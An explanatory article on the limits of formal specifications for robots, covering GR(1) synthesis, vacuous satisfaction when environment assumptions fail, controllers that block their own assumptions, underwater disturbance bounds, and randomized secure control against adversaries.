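# Limits of fixed formal specifications for robots in adversarial or changing environments

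## What a formal specification guarantees a robot

A formal specification states, in logic or mathematics, what a system must achieve and avoid. Computer scientists developed the technique for hardware and software, and roboticists now use it for tasks such as delivering mail in an office or patrolling a building. An engineer can use a specification to prove that a robot's controller, the program that chooses its actions, meets every requirement in the specification. Such techniques are called formal methods.

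The proof can come from verification or synthesis. In verification, an engineer checks a finished system against the specification. In synthesis, an algorithm computes the controller from the specification and returns only controllers that satisfy it, so the result is "correct by construction". *Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018) contrasts synthesis with the usual practice, in which highly trained programmers put a robot's behaviours together by hand and rely on extensive testing to find mistakes. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) points out that tests and simulations, unlike proofs, examine only part of what a program can do, and that field tests can endanger people and the robot itself.

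A proof of this kind is always conditional. It guarantees that the robot does what the specification requires if its surroundings behave as the designer assumed. The logic itself shows most clearly where this condition enters.

### Statements about sequences of events

The smallest unit of a specification is the atomic proposition, a statement that is either true or false at any moment, such as "the robot is in the lab". Some atomic propositions concern the robot. Others concern its environment, which means everything the robot does not control. For example, "there is a cup on the table" can become false while the robot stands still, because a person has taken the cup. During operation, sensors and perception software determine whether each proposition is true, and may reduce a whole camera image to "person detected" or "no person detected". The set of true propositions changes over time,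 and the logic uses only the resulting sequence of sets.

Ordinary logic, with its "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), can describe a single moment in that sequence. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators that relate different moments. "Next" (○) means that a statement holds at the following step. "Until" joins two statements and means that the second comes true at some point and the first holds at every step before then. "Eventually" (◇) and "always" (□) can be defined from these. Writing □◇ before a statement means that at every step the statement is true then or at some later step, so it keeps coming true forever. The reverse order, ◇□, means that from some step onward the statement always holds.

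Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give a formula for a robot that patrols a floor with a kitchen, a meeting room, a charger and a patch of epoxy flooring:

□◇ kitchen ∧ □(kitchen → ○ room) ∧ □◇ recharge ∧ □ wifi ∧ ¬□ epoxy

The formula is meant to require the robot to visit the kitchen and recharge again and again, to be in the meeting room one step after any step in the kitchen, to stay within wifi range, and to keep off the epoxy. But the last clause, ¬□ epoxy, means "it is not the case that the robot is always on the epoxy", and a robot satisfies that by leaving the epoxy once. The prohibition should be written □¬ epoxy, "always not on the epoxy". Specialists made this small mistake in a tutorial on the subject. A controller proved correct against the printed formula could still drive across the epoxy, because the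 proof covers the formula as written and not the intention behind it.

### Assumptions that imply guarantees

No robot can promise to reach a room if anything at all may happen on the way. Roboticists therefore often write a specification as a conditional:

environment assumption → guarantee

The environment assumption is the condition on the surroundings under which the proof holds. The guarantee is what the robot will then do. A widely used version of this form is GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1", a fragment of LTL in which the assumption and the guarantee have the same three parts. An office mail robot, the running example in the 2018 review by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, can illustrate them.

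Initial conditions specify what is true at the start, for instance that no package is in sight. Safety conditions must hold at every step. A safety assumption might be that the robot never senses a package while it is in the lounge, and a safety guarantee might be that the robot never enters the lounge while carrying one. Liveness conditions must come true again and again. For example, a liveness assumption is that packages keep arriving, and a liveness guarantee is that the robot keeps returning to the lounge.

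The arrow means ordinary logical implication, so the whole formula is true when the guarantee holds, and also when the assumption is false, whatever the robot does. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), an early use of GR(1) for robots, states that if the environment breaks the assumption, "there is no guarantee about the behavior of the system". The controller may still do something sensible, but the proof does not ensure it.

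Designers accept the restricted form because it makes synthesis faster. For arbitrary LTL formulas, synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, which rules out all but small problems. For GR(1), it is polynomial in the number of states, where a state is one permitted combination of true and false propositions. GR(1) cannot express some statements, including the ◇□ pattern, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues reported in 2009 that most of the robot tasks they had met fitted the form or could be translated into it. The number of states can still double with each new proposition, so ten propositions allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' program needed about an hour on a desktop computer to synthesize a controller with 50,000 states. Later tools reduce the problem by not listing states one by one, but growth is still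 exponential in the worst case.

### A factory robot and an obstacle

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) gives a small example that contains all of these pieces. A factory floor has four regions: Assembly, Aisle, Walkway and Loading. The robot starts in Assembly and must go to Loading. An obstacle stands in the Walkway, and the robot must never be in the same region as the obstacle. The robot has one skill, move_1, which takes it from Assembly through the Aisle to Loading. The user assumes that the obstacle does not move.

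Let robot(Aisle) mean "the robot is in the Aisle", obstacle(Walkway) mean "the obstacle is in the Walkway", and so on. The specification below uses Meng and Kress-Gazit's formula patterns.

| Part | Environment assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | robot(Assembly) ∧ obstacle(Walkway) | none |
| Safety | □(obstacle(Walkway) → ○ obstacle(Walkway)) | □¬(robot(r) ∧ obstacle(r)), for each region r |
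| Liveness | none | □◇ robot(Loading) |

The safety assumption is that whenever the obstacle is in the Walkway, it is still there at the next step. The safety guarantee is that the robot and the obstacle are never in the same region. The goal is for the robot to be in Loading again and again, because GR(1) allows no other form of goal. A robot that reaches Loading and stays there satisfies this goal.

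Both starting positions are assumptions because the controller reads positions from sensors and decides only which skill to run. The effects of the skill are assumptions for the same reason. For example, move_1 is assumed to take the robot in one step from Assembly to the Aisle, or from the Aisle to Loading. A slipping wheel can therefore break an assumption, just as a moving obstacle can.

The obstacle starts in the Walkway and, under the safety assumption, stays there at every step. Running move_1 takes the robot through Assembly, Aisle and Loading, so it reaches Loading and never shares a region with the obstacle. Each part of this proof relies on an entry in the middle column of the table.

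### Synthesis as a game

Nobody could find the controller for a larger task by inspection. The synthesis algorithm treats the problem as a game between two players, the robot and the environment. At each step, the environment moves first, setting the truth values that the sensors will report, and the robot responds with an action. The initial conditions give the opening position, the safety conditions give the legal moves, and the liveness conditions determine who wins. If the robot has a strategy that wins against every legal sequence of environment moves, that strategy is the controller.

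Calling the environment a player is a way to cover the worst case among the moves that the assumptions permit. It does not imply that the obstacle has intentions. An opponent trying to make the robot fail may take actions that the assumptions rule out.

The algorithm works backwards from the goal. In the factory, it starts with the states in which the robot is in Loading and the obstacle is elsewhere. It then adds every state from which some action leads into that set whatever the environment does next. It first adds the state with the robot in the Aisle and the obstacle in the Walkway, and in the next round it adds the state with the robot in Assembly. When no further state qualifies, the algorithm checks whether the starting state is in the set. In this example it is, and the strategy consists of the action that brought each state into the set. The full GR(1) computation nests this search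 inside two others. One ensures that the robot can keep going from each goal to the next forever. The other counts it as a win for the robot if the environment stops meeting the liveness assumptions made about it.

A specification is realizable if some controller can meet it against every environment behaviour that the assumptions allow. The factory specification is realizable only because of the assumptions in the middle column. Without the assumption that the obstacle stays put, the environment can place the obstacle in Loading and leave it there. No controller can then reach Loading without sharing a region with the obstacle, so the algorithm reports the task as unrealizable.

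Tasks can also be impossible even without obstacles. The instructions may contradict each other ("go to region 1 and never leave region 4"), or the map may contain no route. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found a less obvious contradiction in their 2009 paper. They had written ten rules for a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points. One rule forbade herding a dog and a cat together. Another required the robot to start herding any dog it sensed, unless it was already herding a cat. The first draft of a third required it to start herding a cat unless it was already herding a mouse. The robot cannot follow all three rules when a dog and a cat appear at the same moment. The algorithm produced no controller, and the researchers added an exception for cats that appear alongside dogs. In a handwritten program, the conflict could have gone unnoticed until both animals appeared.

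### Staying safe in continuous motion

Regions and steps are a coarse picture of a machine that moves smoothly. For continuous motion the closest counterpart of "always stay safe" is the control barrier function. Let x be the robot's state, such as its position and speed. The designer picks a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe states, so the safe set consists of all x with h(x) ≥ 0. The designer also needs a model of the motion, commonly of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the command to the motors, f describes how the state changes without a command and g how the command acts on it. A command is acceptable if

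∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge, where h(x) = 0. A robot that starts in the safe set and receives only acceptable commands therefore never leaves it.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall, must stay at least half a metre away, and is controlled by setting its speed. Let h be the distance to the wall minus half a metre, and let α(h) be h multiplied by one per second. The condition then allows a speed of up to 2 metres per second at 2.5 metres from the wall, 0.5 metres per second at one metre, and zero at half a metre.

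The method works as a filter on the commands an ordinary planner proposes. It leaves acceptable commands unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest acceptable one. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) chose the method in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* partly because it needs only a motion model, a barrier function and a proposed command. The filter does not depend on how the planner works, and a computer can calculate the correction fast enough for live control.

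Such methods are already used outside the laboratory. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) reports that mathematical frameworks that define physical safety as staying out of a set of unsafe states have provided strong assurances for autonomous vehicles, drones, four-legged robots and spacecraft. But the barrier condition guarantees safety only if the model matches the real motion and h describes the real hazards. The motors must also be able to deliver an acceptable command in every safe state, and Tumova and colleagues call finding barrier functions that respect the motors' limits a difficult and open problem.

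### Why designers choose known and friendly settings

Within its conditions, the approach offers guarantees that testing cannot. The requirement is exact, so two engineers can settle whether a given behaviour meets it. The proof covers every behaviour in the model, including combinations that no tester would think to try. Engineers learn that a task is impossible before anyone builds or deploys the controller, and they often get a counterexample that shows how the robot would fail. In their 2018 review, Kress-Gazit and colleagues caution that "correct" means correct at the model's level of detail, in any environment that the model includes, and that a physical robot can still fail where the model departs from reality.

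A model can also be detailed and dynamic and still support a proof. Luckcuck and colleagues report that Mitsch and colleagues proved that a ground robot keeps a sufficient distance from both stationary and moving obstacles, with software completing 85 percent of the proof steps automatically. Even a rough model may reveal many bugs. In another study that Luckcuck and colleagues cite, a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that a robot had shown in field tests. That is encouraging, but reproducing known bugs doesn't show that a model can account for surroundings that engineers failed to foresee.

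Most specifications describe places that the designer knows and where nobody is trying to defeat the robot. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that formal approaches commonly require fixed specifications for known, non-adversarial environments. Some of the studies that Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed modelled the robot's decisions but not its environment, and others assumed that the environment was static and known before deployment.

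The habit has practical causes. A formula can cover only things that are represented by propositions, so the designer first needs the map and a list of the relevant objects. The 2009 controllers of Kress-Gazit and colleagues also relied on perfect sensors and a fully known environment. Each additional object adds propositions, which increases the number of states. A robot that is ready for everything may also be too restricted to be useful.

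An environment with too much freedom can block almost any task, so the designer restricts it until the algorithm finds a controller. In a second example, with a robot that carries a cup between tables, Meng and Kress-Gazit introduce assumptions about obstacles and the cup "to ensure the specification is realizable". Other researchers have developed methods that automatically generate the extra assumptions an unrealizable specification needs. A specification can therefore include an assumption because the proof requires it, even if no one has checked that it is true of the building. In the factory example, the whole guarantee depends on an obstacle staying where it is.

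Newer designs that switch an unsafe robot to a simpler, trusted controller have the same dependence. According to *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), they work when their stated models and conditions hold. Nothing guarantees this in homes, streets and busy warehouses, so the proof may not apply there.

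## What happens when an assumption about the environment fails

A specification of the form "assumption → guarantee" is false only when the assumption holds and the guarantee does not. The table gives a run of the factory robot for each of the four combinations. The robot's user assumes that the obstacle stays in the Walkway.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Assumption → guarantee | A run in the factory |
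|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | The obstacle stays put and the robot reaches Loading. |
| true | false | false | The obstacle stays put and the robot never leaves Assembly. |
| false | true | true | The obstacle moves into the Aisle and out again. The robot waits, then crosses to Loading. |
| false | false | true | The obstacle moves into the Aisle and the robot drives into it. |

An implication is vacuously true when it holds only because its "if" part is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) that standard synthesis gives the same value to all three cases in which an implication is true. If the assumption about the environment fails, the formula is therefore satisfied whether the robot waits or collides.

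### A collision that satisfies the specification

At step 0 the robot is in Assembly, the obstacle is in the Walkway, and the controller starts move_1. By step 1 somebody has pushed the obstacle into the Aisle. The robot is still in Assembly, so the two are in different regions and the safety guarantee holds. But the push violates the safety assumption that the obstacle stays put. That assumption covers every step, so it is now false for the whole run. At step 2 move_1 takes the robot into the Aisle, where the obstacle is. This breaks the safety guarantee, but the specification is still true because the assumption is false.

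Synthesis programs usually apply a somewhat stricter rule, under which the robot must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its initial and safety assumptions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule for slugs, the GR(1) program that Meng and Kress-Gazit also used. Under this rule, a later violation by the environment doesn't excuse an earlier collision. The stricter rule makes no difference in the factory, because the assumption fails at step 1, before the collision at step 2.

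At step 2, a real robot's behavior depends on software that the proof does not cover. A synthesized controller is a finite-state machine, in effect a list of sensor inputs and the state that follows each one. Meng and Kress-Gazit define this list as a partial function, so some inputs have no entry. "Robot in Assembly, obstacle in the Aisle" is such an input, since the assumptions rule it out. The controller has no next state, but move_1 is already running and the motors may finish it. A separate collision sensor might stop the robot in time, but the proof does not guarantee this. If the obstacle had arrived one step later, with the robot already in the Aisle, the two would have been in the same region before any controller could respond.

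The release from the guarantee is also permanent. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must answer two kinds of request but never both at once, on the assumption that the two never arrive together. If they do arrive together once, the formula allows the system to ignore every later request. Synthesis programs may use this freedom, for instance to make a controller smaller. In another of their examples, an air traffic system is designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the system may stop serving any of them.

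### Which failures leave the controller without a next move

In the factory failure, a safety assumption breaks in a single step. Any program that compares the sensor readings with the assumption can detect the violation immediately, but the controller has no entry for the situation that follows.

Failures of liveness assumptions are harder to detect. Suppose the office mail robot relies on packages arriving again and again, and the post room closes for good. No single step contradicts the assumption, because a package might still arrive tomorrow. The controller has a defined move at every step, typically to go on waiting, and under the stricter rule it must also keep its safety guarantees, so only the robot's goals lapse. Nobody can establish from observation that the assumption has failed because, as Bloem and colleagues note, the observer may not have waited long enough.

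When one assumption about the environment fails, the specification can stop requiring tasks that the robot could still do. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) considers a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room of an apartment, provided that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut forever, the specification is satisfied whatever the robot does, so the robot need not clean any room, including the rooms it can still enter.

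A skill that stops working as modelled usually breaks a safety assumption. If a wheel slips and move_1 takes the robot into the Walkway instead of the Aisle, the controller receives a sensor input that it has no entry for. Designers can avoid this by listing failure among the skill's possible outcomes. Conner and colleagues do this for skills such as planning a route, which a closed door can prevent, and following a planned path, which a low battery can interrupt. Their controllers have a response to each reported failure, such as trying again or choosing another action.

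If the environment is allowed to report failure once, it may report failure forever, so the designer may need a further assumption about how retries turn out. When Conner and colleagues wrote such an assumption in one particular way, they sometimes got controllers that met the specification but could enter a cycle from which the robot could not reach its goal. They now search every finished controller for dead ends and such cycles, and their software does not build the robot program if it confirms one.

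The effect of a changed map depends on how the designer encoded the map. Raman and Kress-Gazit's *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* uses software that adds the map to the robot's own safety conditions. In its example house, a robot on the porch may stay there or move to the living room or the kitchen. No environment assumption covers the doorways, so a blocked doorway violates none of them. The controller still has a next move, and it can keep commanding the robot to go through the doorway while the robot stands in front of the blockage. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's format, the same blockage could break an assumption. If the robot detours into a region where the skill should not have taken it, the controller has no next move.

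### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

In all these cases the environment violates the assumptions on its own. A controller can also cause the violation, and it then satisfies its specification, which requires the guarantees only when the assumptions hold.

Suppose a warehouse robot must keep unloading parcels from a cart onto a shelf. The cart reaches the loading bay through a single lane and stops if the robot is in the way. The robot can unload the cart from its place beside the shelf, but it is also free to drive into the lane. The designer writes two assumptions and one guarantee:

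- □◇ cart(Bay): the cart keeps coming to the bay.
- □((¬cart(Bay) ∧ robot(Lane)) → ○ ¬cart(Bay)): a cart outside the bay cannot enter it while the robot is in the lane.
- □◇ unload: the robot keeps unloading parcels.

One controller keeps the robot beside the shelf and unloads every cart that arrives. Another parks the robot in the lane before the first cart arrives and leaves it there. The robot then blocks the cart from reaching the bay, which makes the first assumption false and the specification true, even though the robot never touches a parcel. The parked robot breaks no safety guarantee, so the stricter rule does not exclude the second controller. Both controllers are winning, so the synthesis algorithm may return either.

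Krishna and colleagues find the same fault in their vacuum robot, which can stand beside a door forever so that the door never opens. The problem also occurs outside invented examples. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools often produce controllers that actively prevent an assumption from holding. Bloem and colleagues compare such controllers to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured, then injures one in the last few minutes.

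The stricter rule does remove some of these controllers. Bloem and colleagues consider a system that must grant each request at the next step. The designer assumes that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before the system has granted it. By never granting anything, the system prevents a second request, which makes the first assumption false. The stricter rule excludes this strategy because the first missed grant breaks a safety guarantee while the environment is still meeting its safety assumptions. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, no single missed grant breaks the guarantee, and the system can again satisfy the specification by never granting anything.

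Before building anything, designers can test whether a specification lets the robot win by violating an assumption about its environment. They drop all the robot's obligations, give it a goal that can never come true, and run the synthesis algorithm on the result. The robot can win this altered game only by making an assumption false. If it cannot win, the specification is called well-separated. Conner and colleagues include this check in their software. The cart specification fails the check because the robot can win by parking in the lane. Failure means only that the specification permits the fault, so a particular controller computed from it may still behave well.

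Majumdar and colleagues instead changed the algorithm so that it returns only controllers that always leave the environment able to meet its liveness assumptions. It would therefore never return the parked-robot controller. The new algorithm needs four nested searches where the usual GR(1) algorithm needs three, but the computing time of both grows at the same rate as problems get larger.

### Four aims for a synthesized system

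Bloem and colleagues argue that the plain implication captures correctness and little else that people want from a system. They propose four aims.

The ordinary correctness requirement is that a robot must not fail when its environment behaves as assumed. It doesn't restrict what the robot does if an assumption fails.

"Don't be lazy" requires the controller to maintain a guarantee that it can still enforce after an assumption fails. As long as the obstacle stays in the Aisle, the factory robot can avoid a collision by remaining in Assembly, so a controller that meets this aim would keep it there. When the robot cannot fully comply with its specification, it should come as close as it can, so that a small violation by the environment leads to only a small violation by the robot.

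"Never give up" concerns guarantees that the controller cannot enforce. The factory robot cannot make the obstacle leave the Aisle, so in the worst case it will never reach Loading, but it should still cross if the Aisle clears. The same principle is a reason not to use an algorithm that reports "unrealizable" and returns no controller. The air traffic system might handle far more than 100 planes as long as they do not all signal an emergency at the same time, and the mere possibility that they could is a poor reason to turn them away.

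"Cooperate" rules out the robot parked in the lane. It also means that the controller should, where possible, help the environment meet the assumptions, for example by clearing the lane when a cart approaches.

To express cooperation, Bloem and colleagues rank the four combinations of assumption and guarantee. The best outcome is that both hold. The second is that the guarantee holds although the assumption fails, the third is that the guarantee fails although the assumption holds, and the worst is that both fail. This ranking conflicts with the implication, which treats the worst outcome as a success and the third as the only failure.

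Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found none that met all four aims. The plain implication met only the first. They also doubted that one best solution exists, since the right balance may depend on the application. Combining the aims also takes a lot of computation. According to Krishna and colleagues, the straightforward way to build a controller that never blocks its own assumptions, and still does as much as possible when some of them fail, takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of assumptions and guarantees. Their faster method prepares one strategy for each set of assumptions that might hold and switches between them as the robot observes its surroundings. This method assumes that the robot's actions don't affect which doors keep opening, as long as the robot doesn't block them. A person who shuts doors in response to the robot would violate that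 assumption.

### Strong assumptions and weak ones

Designers could avoid many of these failures by assuming less about the environment, but the controller must then handle the additional behaviors that the weaker assumptions allow.

In the factory example, the strong assumption that the obstacle never moves fails the first time anyone pushes it. Meng and Kress-Gazit report that weakening the assumption just enough to let the obstacle move from the Walkway to the Aisle makes the specification unrealizable. The obstacle may enter the Aisle and stay there, and the robot's only skill, move_1, leads through the Aisle. If the designer drops the assumption altogether, the obstacle may enter any region at any time, including the one the robot is in, so even a robot that never moves cannot guarantee safety.

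Raman and Kress-Gazit call these two ways of losing livelock and deadlock. In a livelock, the environment can keep the robot from one of its goals forever, as the obstacle does by staying in the Aisle. In a deadlock, the environment can force the robot into a situation where every possible move breaks a safety condition.

As a compromise, a designer might assume that the obstacle may enter the Aisle but will always eventually leave. Meng and Kress-Gazit describe an earlier recovery method in which the user supplies this assumption and the robot waits for the Aisle to clear. The assumption is plausible in a busy factory. But if somebody abandons the obstacle in the Aisle, the robot will wait forever, because this is a liveness assumption and no observation can prove that it has failed.

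An assumption of this kind can even be too weak for synthesis. Krishna and colleagues point out that doors that keep opening could open only while the vacuum robot is far away and close whenever it tries to pass. Real doors hardly ever behave like that, but because the assumption permits it, the algorithm finds no controller.

Adding an assumption can only make a specification easier to satisfy. Raman and Kress-Gazit showed an extreme case with a robot that plays hide-and-seek in a house. They instructed it to visit the porch and never to be on the porch, and no controller could do both. They then added the impossible assumption that the robot hears a whistle and does not hear it at the same moment. The algorithm now returned a controller with a single state, in which the robot stayed on the porch indefinitely. Their software warns the user about controllers this trivial, but it would not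 warn about an assumption that is possible but false in the building where the robot works.

Designers can also keep the task and give the robot a new skill, as Meng and Kress-Gazit do by adding a route through the Walkway. Another option is to require less of the robot. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes earlier work that weakens the assumptions to fit a violation that has occurred, then searches for guarantees that a controller can still meet.

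### How strong a current an underwater vehicle can withstand

The same choice arises when the environment pushes continuously on the robot, as wind and water do. The assumption is then that the disturbance d stays within some set D. The model of the motion is ẋ = f(x, u, d), where x is the state and u is the command, and the controller must succeed for every d in D. For an underwater vehicle, D would be a range of currents, which engineers find hard to estimate. According to Tumova and colleagues, there may be no feasible plan if the estimate is too cautious, and the result may be "catastrophic failure" if it is too low.

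In *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets*, Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova (2024) compute the largest D under which the vehicle can still complete its task, instead of asking the designer to supply D. They also compute the controllers that achieve it. They write the task in signal temporal logic (STL), which is related to LTL but describes continuous motion and has operators with time limits. For example, □ with the interval [7, 8] means "at every moment from second 7 to second 8".

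The algorithm starts with a range of currents larger than the vehicle could withstand and works backwards from the final target. It finds every state from which some sequence of commands reaches the target on time, whatever the current does within that range. As in GR(1) synthesis, this is a game against the worst case, and the current can even change in response to each command. If these states do not cover the vehicle's whole starting region, the algorithm reduces the range slightly and tries again. It repeats this for each earlier stage of the task. Because it requires success from every point of each region, it may underestimate the currents the vehicle can tolerate.

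In a first simulation, the vehicle had to stay in a narrow corridor beside rocks between seconds 7 and 8 while a current pushed it sideways. In the model, the vehicle's side has ten times the area of its front. The computed controller turned the vehicle to face along the current, which reduced the push, and it tolerated any disturbance between −1 and 1 in the model's units. A plan that only maximised the distance from the rocks would have left the side exposed to the current.

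A second simulation offered a choice between two inspection routes. One tolerated currents of up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis, and the other only 0.15. The hardest part of the better route was holding position in one area for half a second against a sideways current. Depending on the timing of an earlier visit, the vehicle could withstand 0.3 metres per second there or only 0.05. A designer who fixed the schedule before estimating the current could easily have missed this. The whole computation took 93 seconds.

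With such a number, an operator can measure the current on the day and decide whether to launch, as Tumova and colleagues suggest. This is better than guessing D at the design stage. However, the guarantee still holds only if the current stays within the bound, and the measurement may be wrong or the current may strengthen during the dive. Above 0.3 metres per second, the vehicle's controller would still issue a command at every moment, unlike the factory controller, but the proof would no longer ensure that those commands complete the inspection.

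## How an opponent differs from an unlucky environment

Synthesis prepares a robot for the worst moves the assumptions allow. An opponent, someone who chooses actions to make the robot fail, looks for moves they rule out. The factory's obstacle may never enter the Aisle by chance, but an opponent who has watched the robot for a morning may try that move first, because the controller has no response to it.

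How often an assumption fails therefore depends on who is in the building. A manager can count how often staff leave a trolley in the Aisle, and may accept one failed delivery a year. But that count doesn't predict what will happen once somebody gains from stopping the robot. Computer-controlled machines have been attractive targets in many applications, according to Niu's 2022 thesis, *Secure Control for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Under Temporal Logic Constraints*.

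### Chance, the worst case and an opponent who watches

A random disturbance follows fixed probabilities that do not depend on the robot's plans. For example, a wheel slips on one run in fifty, whether or not the slip does any harm, so the designer looks for the controller with the highest probability of success.

Worst-case models of disturbance, such as those used in GR(1) synthesis and for the underwater vehicle's currents, do not include probabilities. The controller must succeed even against sequences of disturbances that would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

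An opponent can study the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and then choose the actions that work best against it. A policy may include chance, such as "take the left corridor four times in ten". An opponent who watches the robot can learn those odds, but not which corridor it will take today. Niu and Clark, in *Secure Control Under Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, therefore argue for modeling attackers separately. Unlike random errors, attackers adapt to the particular controller. They also have limited information about the robot's state and commands, unlike the uncertainties in a worst-case model, so a robot that acts at random may be able to frustrate them.

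### Two doors

Suppose a robot must go through door A or door B to reach its goal, and one of the doors is blocked. The robot has one attempt and must choose a door before it can see which is blocked. If the door it chooses is open, it succeeds with probability 0.9 for door A and 0.6 for door B. If the door is blocked, it fails.

Let p be the probability that the robot chooses A. If chance blocks either door with equal probability, the robot succeeds with probability

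½ · 0.9p + ½ · 0.6(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.15p

This rises with p, so the best policy is always to choose A, which succeeds 45% of the time.

An opponent who knows p can do better than chance. Blocking A leaves the robot a success probability of 0.6(1 − p), and blocking B leaves it 0.9p. The opponent blocks the door that leaves the robot the lower probability. If the robot always chooses A, the opponent blocks A and the robot never succeeds. The robot does best when the two probabilities are equal, at p = 0.4, where it succeeds 36% of the time whichever door is blocked. It uses the better door less than half the time because the opponent would most like to block that door.

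| Policy | Neither door blocked | One door blocked at random | Opponent who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| Always B | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| A half the time | 75% | 37.5% | 30% |
| A with probability 0.4 | 72% | 36% | 36% |

Ordinary synthesis gives no help here. No choice of door is certain to succeed, so the task is unrealizable.

When there is no opponent, the mixed policy lowers the robot's chance of success by nine percentage points if doors are blocked at random and by eighteen if both are open. Whether the robot should mix therefore depends on how likely an opponent is. Suppose one is present with probability q, and otherwise both doors are open. Always choosing A then succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − q), and the mixed policy with probability 0.72(1 − q) + 0.36q. The two are equal at q = 1/3, so the robot should always choose A below that threshold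 and mix above it. If doors are blocked at random when there is no opponent, the threshold falls to 1/5. Both thresholds are high for most warehouses, though perhaps not for a robot that guards a warehouse.

The advantage also disappears if the opponent can act after seeing the robot's choice. Every policy in the table scores zero against someone who waits until the robot turns towards a door and then blocks it.

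Randomness helps much more if the robot can try again. With a fresh draw each time, the mixed policy fails five times in a row with probability 0.64⁵, so it succeeds within five attempts about 89% of the time. A robot that always chooses A can fail every time, no matter how many attempts it makes.

Niu and Clark (2019), in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, give a similar example in which a robot and an adversary simultaneously choose "move" or "stay". They conclude that a robot that chooses at random will eventually reach the next position with probability 1. Under their printed rules, however, the robot advances only if both choose "move", so an adversary who always chooses "stay" can hold it in place forever. Their conclusion would be correct if the robot advanced whenever the two choices matched.

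### Computing a policy against an opponent

Niu and Clark extend the two-door calculation to any task written in LTL, including the ◇□ pattern that GR(1) excludes. Their opponent can add a push u_A to the controller's command u_C or block the command.

The model is a stochastic game between the controller and its opponent, in which each step depends on both players' actions and on chance. Pr(s, u_C, u_A, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to s′ when the controller chooses u_C and the opponent chooses u_A. To estimate these probabilities, an algorithm divides the space into cells, simulates many moves from each cell under every pair of actions, and records where the robot ends up.

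The controller commits first. It fixes a policy μ, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The opponent may observe the robot for as long as they like and then fix a policy τ of their own. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the controller as leader and the opponent as follower. Within each step both players act at once, so the opponent knows the odds but not the draw. For a specification φ, the controller's aim is

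max over μ of (min over τ of Pr(φ))

Niu and Clark look for the policy with the highest probability of success when the opponent responds as harmfully as possible. They consider only policies that depend on the current state, not on earlier history.

An LTL formula can describe an endless run, which no algorithm can follow to its end, so Niu and Clark convert the problem into one of reaching certain states. They first translate the formula into an automaton that tracks how much of the task the robot has done. They then pair the automaton's states with the robot's positions, so that "at the depot with one parcel delivered" and "at the depot with two delivered" become different states of a larger game.

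The algorithm then looks for accepting states, from which the controller can satisfy the formula with probability 1 whatever the opponent does. It removes every action that could, under some attack, take the robot outside the candidate set, and then every state with no actions left. It repeats this until nothing changes, and keeps the sets in which the robot can also satisfy the formula. Niu and Clark prove that, for any fixed controller policy, the worst-case probability of satisfying the formula over all opponent strategies equals the worst-case probability of reaching an accepting state.

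What remains is to compute v(s), the best probability of reaching an accepting state from s that the controller can secure. The algorithm sets v to 1 at accepting states and 0 elsewhere, and then repeatedly updates every other state:

v(s) ← max over μ of min over τ of Σ μ(s, u_C) · τ(s, u_A) · Pr(s, u_C, u_A, s′) · v(s′)

The sum runs over both players' actions and all possible next states. Each update is a small version of the two-door problem. With v = 1 at the goal, the value of the two-door problem is the maximum of min(0.9p, 0.6(1 − p)) over all p, which is 0.36. The values never fall from one round to the next and cannot exceed 1, so they converge.

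### How much the secure policy gains

Niu and Clark tested the method in a simulation of a remotely controlled delivery drone. The drone had to visit three destinations in order, return home and stay there, and never enter an obstacle. Along each axis, the drone's commands could range from −0.3 to 0.3 and the opponent's interference from −0.2 to 0.2. The simulation also included a little random disturbance. The combined game had 2,000 states. Estimating the transition probabilities took about 15 minutes on a laptop, and computing the policy took 45 seconds.

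Niu and Clark compared this secure policy with one computed as if there were no opponent, starting at eight intersections on the map. Under attack, the second policy completed the task with a probability between 17% and 61%, depending on the starting point, while the secure policy achieved between 49% and 90%. They report an average improvement of 90.87%, which is the average of the eight relative gains. The mean probability of success rose from about 37% to 65%.

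That is a large gain, but the secure drone still fails about one time in three, and the result is a probability, whereas ordinary synthesis gives a yes or no. In their earlier example, a robot crossing a floor of 25 squares was certain to succeed only if it started on the goal square. The drone study also gives no figures for flights without an attack, so it does not show how much the protection impairs normal flights.

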